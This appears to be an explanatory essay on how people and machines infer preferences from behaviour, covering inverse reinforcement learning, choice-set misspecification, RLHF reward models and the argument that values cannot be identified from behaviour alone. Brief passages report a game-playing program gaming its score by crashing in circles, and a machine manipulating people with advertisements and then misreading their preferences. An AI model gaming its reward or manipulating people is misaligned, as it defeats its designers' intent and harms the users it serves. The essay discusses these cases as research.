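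But an observer who allows for invented rewards has to spread probability across them, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose, for example, that the woman could reach the pear by 1,000 different paths, and the observer thinks she might have a special fondness for any one of them, each equally likely. Under that theory, each path has a probability of 0.001. Under the theory that she simply wants the pear, the direct path has a probability of 0.7 and a particular double loop 0.0001. If she walks straight there, the odds shift by a factor of 700 in favour of simply wanting the pear. If she makes the double loop, they shift by a factor of 10 in favour of a special fondness. The observer can therefore explain any action, but will infer special tastes only when ordinary ones explain the action badly.

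Explanations that appeal to special tastes can also be tested. If a woman circles the stall because she enjoys it, she should do it again tomorrow, and the explanation loses support if she walks straight to the pear. A fixed utility function also rules out some patterns of choice. If she takes a pear over an apple, an apple over a plum and a plum over a pear, all equally easy to reach, no fixed set of values and costs can explain her choices without noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a related test from economics that estimates both a person's rewards and their cost of acquiring information, so it tests for limited rationality instead of assuming it.

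This reply shows that an observer's theory of the woman can have testable content. Psychologists' theory of the observer faces the same objection, because they can add a new cost to the observer's model whenever people's judgments don't fit. They can answer it by setting the costs beforehand and then making predictions about people's judgments that could prove wrong.

Gershman and colleagues' study passes this test most simply. If people assume efficiency, they should expect the commuter to take a shortcut they have never seen him use, and nearly all participants did. Bas and Mascaro also made a risky prediction, that the copied detour would put the inefficient leader ahead, although adding the two known effects would have left it behind. But they predicted only the direction, and results from small groups can be misleading. Bavard and colleagues' results show that a rational model can fail,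 since the ideal observer's definite predictions about learning from speed were wrong. That failure concerns how well observers reason and leaves open whether they expect other people to be efficient.

Chen and colleagues partly succeed. A language model, not the researchers, listed what else the pair might have done and rated the effort and risk of each action, without seeing the participants' answers. The researchers also took the weights for desire, effort and discomfort from the food experiments and used them to predict judgments about towels and secrets. These predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the judgments, compared with 0.988 when the weights were fitted to the new judgments. We would expect this if discomfort is a real part of how people think and not something added to make the model fit. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, they re-estimated some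 other settings for the new experiments, and the reweighted alternatives are the kind of later addition that the sceptic objects to.

Evans and colleagues have the weakest defence. They took hyperbolic discounting from earlier research rather than inventing it to fit their participants, but agreement on the three best of four types of explanation is a lenient test. They could make it stricter by asking people to predict Alice's next lunch after the doughnut shop on her route has moved across town. People who think she gave in to temptation should expect her to reach the café, while those who think she prefers that shop's doughnuts should expect her to go to its new location.

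## What the accounts imply for machines that learn values from behaviour

A machine whose goal is written by hand may do something nobody wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* mentions a program that was trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing around in circles. The alternative is to have the machine infer what people want from their behaviour.

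Inverse reinforcement learning is inverse planning with a machine as the onlooker. The machine observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The first methods, which Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel published between 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers later switched to a method from 2008 that applies the softmax rule to whole paths.

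A reward function is usually shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains, and it carries over better to new situations. A robot that copied the woman at the fruit stall would always walk the length of the table, even if the stallholder moved the pears to the near end, whereas a robot that had learned that she liked pears could take one from there.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, write that psychologists try to explain how people learn so much from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, whereas engineers usually fit their models to large collections of expert behaviour. More data reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about what the person was choosing between.

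### Three robots at the fruit stall

Suppose a robot will soon deliver the woman's fruit, and it watches her on 100 visits to find out whether she prefers apples or pears. The stall has nine apples and one pear each time. What the robot records depends on which account its designers follow:

- A path learner records where she goes and how much effort each kind of fruit takes.
- A frequency learner records how often she takes each kind and how much of it is on the table.
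- A choice-set learner records every piece of fruit she could have taken and what each would have cost her.

Let the woman follow the softmax rule with κ at 1 and treat each piece of fruit as a separate option. Fruit at the far end costs her 2 units more than fruit by the entrance. Over many visits, her choices will then satisfy

ln(pears taken / apples taken) = preference for pears − extra cost of a pear − ln 9

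The last term, ln 9 or about 2.2, is there because the stall has nine apples for every pear. Each robot solves the equation for her preference, but the path learner leaves out that term and the frequency learner leaves out the extra cost. The table shows what they infer if she takes the pear on 23 visits out of 100. A positive number means she prefers pears.

| Where the fruit lies | Path learner | Frequency learner | Choice-set learner |
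|---|---|---|---|
| Nine apples by the entrance, pear at the far end | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| All equally far away | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pear by the entrance, nine apples at the far end | −3.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The last column is her true preference. Depending on the layout, the same 23 pears can come from a woman who loves pears, one who mildly prefers them or one who prefers apples. The frequency learner can't distinguish these cases, so in the last row it would bring pears to someone who would rather have an apple. The path learner makes the opposite mistake when all the fruit is equally far away. It infers that she prefers apples because she takes them on most visits, but she does so only because there are nine of them. Observing 10,000 visits would increase both robots' confidence but not their accuracy.

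The choice-set learner is right only because it divides up the options the same way she does. If she first decides between "apple" and "pear", the nine apples count as one option, so the path learner's column is correct and the choice-set learner is off by 2.2 in every row. The robot could test this by waiting until the stall has 18 apples. With all the fruit equally far away, she would then take the pear on about 13 visits in 100 if she treats each fruit as a separate option, but still on 23 if she chooses by kind.

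### Options the person never had

A robot also has to know which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices, though a cheaper pack with more peanuts is also on the shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

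Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of a person and the way the person chooses. Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch in the choice set. They simulated a person who picked the best route she knew through a grid containing lava and a goal. A simulated robot saw her route and used softmax and Bayes' rule to infer her preferences, but it assumed a different set of routes from the one she knew. The robot then planned its own route.

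They measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse its route was for the person than the route it would have planned with the right choice set. Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. Each row averages 24 cases:

| How the robot's choice set differed from the person's | Who had the best route | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked some of her routes | Both | 0.04 |
| It had extra routes | Both | −0.04 |
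| Each had routes the other lacked | Both | −0.001 |
| It had extra routes | Only the robot | 0.23 |
| Each had routes the other lacked | Only the robot | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few large regrets, the worst of which was 24.7. These happened when the person's route was the worst one in the robot's set. The robot then inferred the opposite of her actual preferences.

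Suppose the woman at the fruit stall dislikes soft pears and arrives late, when only a soft pear and a very soft one are left. She takes the soft one. If each step in softness changes a pear's utility by 1 unit, up or down depending on her taste, an observer who knows what was left will put the odds at 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes softness. A robot that calculates as if she chose from a firm pear, a slightly soft one and the soft one will put the odds at 7.4 to 1 that she likes softness. Adding the very soft pear to the robot's calculation would lower those odds to 2.7 to 1, still in favour of the wrong answer.

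Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of a large choice set, since a robot whose choice set includes all of the person's options can't make the worst kind of mistake. Their numbers support this only weakly. A regret of −0.04 is indistinguishable from zero when individual results vary as much as theirs did, and a few extreme cases account for most of the difference between the last two rows. They also drew most of the choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

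They did test one realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. That one extra route made its estimate of what she wanted badly wrong, with a regret of 0.67, so assuming a larger choice set isn't always safer.

### Do nine apples count as nine options?

A large choice set also tends to contain options that are nearly the same. This matters most for robots that learn from movement, because a slight change to any path produces another path. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people respond to near-duplicates as the softmax rule predicts.

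In one experiment, people saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route to the goal. One group had one good route around the obstacle on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group had the same choice plus two more routes on the right, all of the same length. Softmax treats these as new options and predicts that only 23 per cent will go left, but 41 per cent did.

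The researchers' alternative, called LESS, divides each route's softmax weight by the number of similar routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route) / density of similar routes

The density rises smoothly as routes become more alike, so the designer doesn't have to divide the routes into groups. In this experiment, LESS treats the three routes on the right as one and predicts that 47.5 per cent will still go left. The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

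The 41 per cent comes from the five-route group, which had only 37 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 57 per cent. If 41 per cent is right, the three similar routes together drew people as if they were 1.3 options. At the fruit stall, LESS would count nine identical apples as one option and so give the same answers as the path learner. If people treat fruit as they treated these routes, those answers would be closer to the truth than the choice-set learner's.

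Near-duplicates also affect how much a robot learns from each demonstration. If a person takes a route with many similar alternatives, softmax gives that route a low probability under every hypothesis, including the right one, and the robot learns too little. It learns too much from a route with few similar alternatives. Bobu and colleagues ran 1,200 simulations in which the person chose by LESS and 1,200 in which the person chose by softmax. The robot inferred the person's goals better when it assumed the rule the person was using, so LESS improves inference only if it describes people correctly.

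They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The robot couldn't consider every possible path, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the robot learned from a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent answers than softmax from one sample to the next in two of the three tasks. When it learned from all 12 at once, softmax was more consistent. The experiment couldn't show which rule was more accurate, because the researchers had no independent measure of what the participants wanted.

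### Learning from ratings in pairs and in threes

Developers who train language models avoid some of these problems by asking people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices by the rule

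P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the softmax rule with two options, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer answer A, its score should be 1 unit higher than B's. The reward model therefore inverts a choice rule, much as the onlooker at the fruit stall does. The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores.

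As Freedman and colleagues note, the choice set in a comparison is just the two options shown. Neither option is farther away than the other. The peanut problem can still arise, because a rater who overlooks a false claim in the more polished answer will choose that answer, and the reward model will treat the choice as a considered judgment.

The rule also assumes a single scale of value for everyone. Suppose half the raters strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones. Each kind of answer will win half the time, and the reward model will give them equal scores, as it would if nobody cared about length.

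In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied the closely related problem of learning which tastes go together, such as a liking for two similar films. In their model, called a correlated probit, the values people place on the options follow a bell curve, and a table of correlations records which likings go together. They proved that even an unlimited number of paired comparisons can't identify this table, because infinitely many tables fit the same choices equally well.

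An example with fruit shows why. Customers choose among an apple and two varieties of pear, and every pair splits them evenly:

| How customers' tastes for the two pears are related | Any two fruits | Customers who pick the apple from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50–50 | 33% |
| Closely related (correlation 0.9) | 50–50 | 45% |
| Identical | 50–50 | 50% |

The paired choices are the same in every row. When all three fruits are on offer, however, customers who see the two pears as much the same split their pear choices between them, and the apple's share rises. The softmax rule always gives the apple a third of the choices, but the apple's actual share shows how similar the pears seem to customers. This is the red bus and blue bus problem in reverse. If the robot watched the woman choose many times between two apples and a pear, it could use the same test to learn whether she treats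 nine apples as nine options.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that three-way choices are enough to recover all the correlations, however many options there are. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, they presented the work at a machine-learning conference in April 2026, and a mixture of two-way and three-way choices is also enough. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so doubling the options requires about four times as many answers.

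That guarantee is less practical than it sounds, because the number of answers the proof requires also depends on how rare the least common ranking of any three options is. If that ranking becomes half as common, the required number rises by a factor of nearly 17 million. Far fewer answers may be enough, but the proof doesn't show that.

The researchers also tested how well different models could predict which of two items a person would prefer from that person's ranking of four others. In some simulations, all the options were equally popular but people's preferences for them were correlated. The model trained on three-way choices was then right 67 or 79 per cent of the time, depending on the pattern of correlations, while the softmax model did no better than chance. With real data, the gain almost disappeared. Accuracy rose from 66 to 68 per cent for a set of sushi rankings, and the two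 models were within a percentage point of each other for films and jokes. Some films and dishes are more popular than others, and a model that uses only this popularity is already nearly as accurate.

The correlations mattered more when the models had to choose a set of options. For the best two-item sushi menu, the softmax model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two dishes with the highest average value. The three-way model picked ordinary tuna and sea urchin, because people who dislike one often like the other. Training a language model to give every user the same kind of answer is like choosing a one-dish menu, where knowing the correlations helps little. Knowing them would help more in a system that adapts to each user or offers several answers.

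### Language models as onlookers

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models interpret people's choices as other people do. (This is Ryan Liu, not the Liu of the infant experiments.) They gave several models the 47 choices that Jern and colleagues had used, which involved bags of candy or electric shocks, and asked them to infer the chooser's preferences. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97.

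The researchers also used the models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 problems involving gambles, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $10. On this measure, a perfectly rational gambler takes the option with the highest expected value, the average payout over many tries. The gamble pays $6 on average, but many people would take the certain $5.

| Who or what | Correlation with people's actual choices | Correlation with the highest expected value |
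|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The models predicted that people would be much more rational than they are. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to people's actual choices.

Scoring explains only some of the gap in the last column. The models gave one all-or-nothing prediction per problem, while the human figure is the share of people who chose each option, which can't match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly. But the pattern was similar, though slightly weaker, when the models predicted the share directly.

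Liu and colleagues connect the two results by noting that people also expect others to be more rational than those others really are, so a language model that makes the same mistake will agree with people about what a choice reveals. The tested models date from 2024, and their training text may have included Jern and colleagues' 2017 paper, so the test would be more convincing with current models and a new set of cards.

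*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested a hybrid of a language model and inverse planning on a task in which an agent walks towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed. The language model suggests what the agent might like and estimates how probable each action would be under each suggestion, and inverse planning then combines the estimates. The study judged the hybrid against a purely Bayesian observer. Agreement with that observer would show that a system reasons correctly, but not that it reasons as people do, because people don't always reason correctly.

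A language model might also interpret people by working out what it would choose in their place, in which case its own habits of choice would affect its interpretations. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context shifts language models' choices much as it shifts people's, but the models lack people's unstable sensitivity to price. It warns that a match between the choices of people and models doesn't show that the same process produced them. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.97.

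### The same behaviour, opposite values

Suppose a robot had the right choice set, the right costs and unlimited data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that it still couldn't work out what a person values from behaviour alone. The argument goes as follows:

1. What a person does depends on her reward function and on her planner, which is whatever turns her rewards into actions. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes.
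2. At best, a robot could learn her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly that policy. The policy therefore rules out no reward function.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd combinations of rewards and planner are among the simplest that fit.
5. The combination that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these.
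6. The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't learn by watching them.

The fruit stall has room for several such combinations, all of which predict the same behaviour on every visit:

| What the woman values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Pears above apples, and less walking | She usually does what is best for her |
| Apples above pears, and more walking | She usually does what is worst for her |
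| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| Doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always takes the immediate reward |

A robot that only has to predict her next visit can use any row. If it has to bring her fruit, it needs to know which row is true, because it should bring pears if the first is true and apples if the second is.

The fourth premise is the surprising one, since scientists routinely reject absurd theories for being needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe something. Applying the woman's planner to her rewards gives her policy, so no combination that produces the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed routine is the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as simple as a combination can be. The second row is the first with two minus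 signs added, so simplicity hardly helps to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

They argue for the fifth premise without proving it. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy doesn't determine which part of such a pattern is bias and which is taste, and people disagree about what is rational. The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this premise, though, because even if the reasonable account were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

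Watching the woman in more situations would not settle the question, because the second premise already assumes the robot knows everything she would ever do, and the four rows still fit. More situations can remove much of the ambiguity when a person always chooses perfectly.

Another reply is to choose a different measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time and requiring the rewards and the planner to be about equally complicated. They find absurd combinations that pass both tests. They concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, so a language with the right facts about human psychology built in could make the reasonable account the shortest, but choosing that language would itself be an assumption about people.

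A robot could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, because he seems confident, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, anyone could read the code to see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To do the same with a human brain, the robot would need to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that also requires assumptions.

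The most important reply is that people infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The naive utility calculus is a good candidate for some of them, since an observer who starts from it will reject the explanation that the woman usually does what is worst for her. The six-month-olds expected a ball to jump efficiently even though they had only seen it jump for no reason, which suggests that people may have part of this assumption very early in life.

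Designers could build the same assumptions into a machine and estimate the rest from data. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tried something similar on language models. It estimated each model's values in one game and how reliably it acted on them, then used both estimates to predict its choices in another game. Including both improved the predictions, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish a unique way to separate values from reliability. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since several combinations of the two can predict choices equally well.

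### What an onlooker would infer and what the person values

A machine could aim to infer what a human observer would infer from someone's behaviour, or what that person actually values. Both aims would give the same answer if observers were always right. Liu and colleagues' results show how much the answers can differ. They found that a language model agreed almost perfectly with people about what choices reveal, while making the same mistake people make about how others choose.

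The cognitive evidence supports the first aim. Nearly all the experiments tested models against observers' judgments, and the characters had no real preferences to test against. Squirrel, for example, was a puppet and had no preference for red discs. Jern and colleagues' model predicted what students would say about someone who had picked a bag of candy, but nobody had asked such a person how much they liked it.

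Results were mixed when researchers could check observers' inferences against the truth. Observers who watched dictators divide points in Bavard and colleagues' study estimated the dictators' preferred split well, but those choices had no hidden costs or missing options, and the observers knew exactly what was on offer. In other settings, people seem to underestimate how much habit influences behaviour. A machine that copied human observers would also copy their mistakes.

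Robots that work with people need to anticipate how people will interpret their movements. If a robot reaches past a near cup for a far one, someone watching will assume it has a reason. A machine also needs to recognise when a person is acting for its benefit. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, people crossed a grid where stepping on tiles of some colours lost them points. One group just did the task, while the other also tried to show an observer which colours were safe. An inverse reinforcement learning program estimated the point values better from the second group's routes.

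To pursue the second aim, a machine needs an accurate account of how people really choose. Ho and Griffiths report progress with a collection of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. With that much data, a neural network predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. A mixture of classic theories did equally well with far less data, so those theories were still useful.

Yet even a perfect predictor would give the machine only the person's policy, the starting point of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They also point out that a machine can change the behaviour it learns from. If it shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the products, it may wrongly infer that they like the products. An accurate model of how people respond to advertising would help the machine predict and cause those purchases, but it would not show whether the buyers are glad they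 made them.

Someone has to decide whether a person's values are best shown by her everyday choices, by what she says after reflection, or by whether she later regrets a choice. Studies of observers can show which kinds of evidence people already trust, but not which kinds a machine should use. If a woman at a fruit stall takes pears only out of habit and would enjoy an apple just as much, a robot that imitated onlookers perfectly would still conclude that she prefers pears. The robot could test this by giving her an apple and later asking how she liked it, but it would still have to assume that her answer was sincere.
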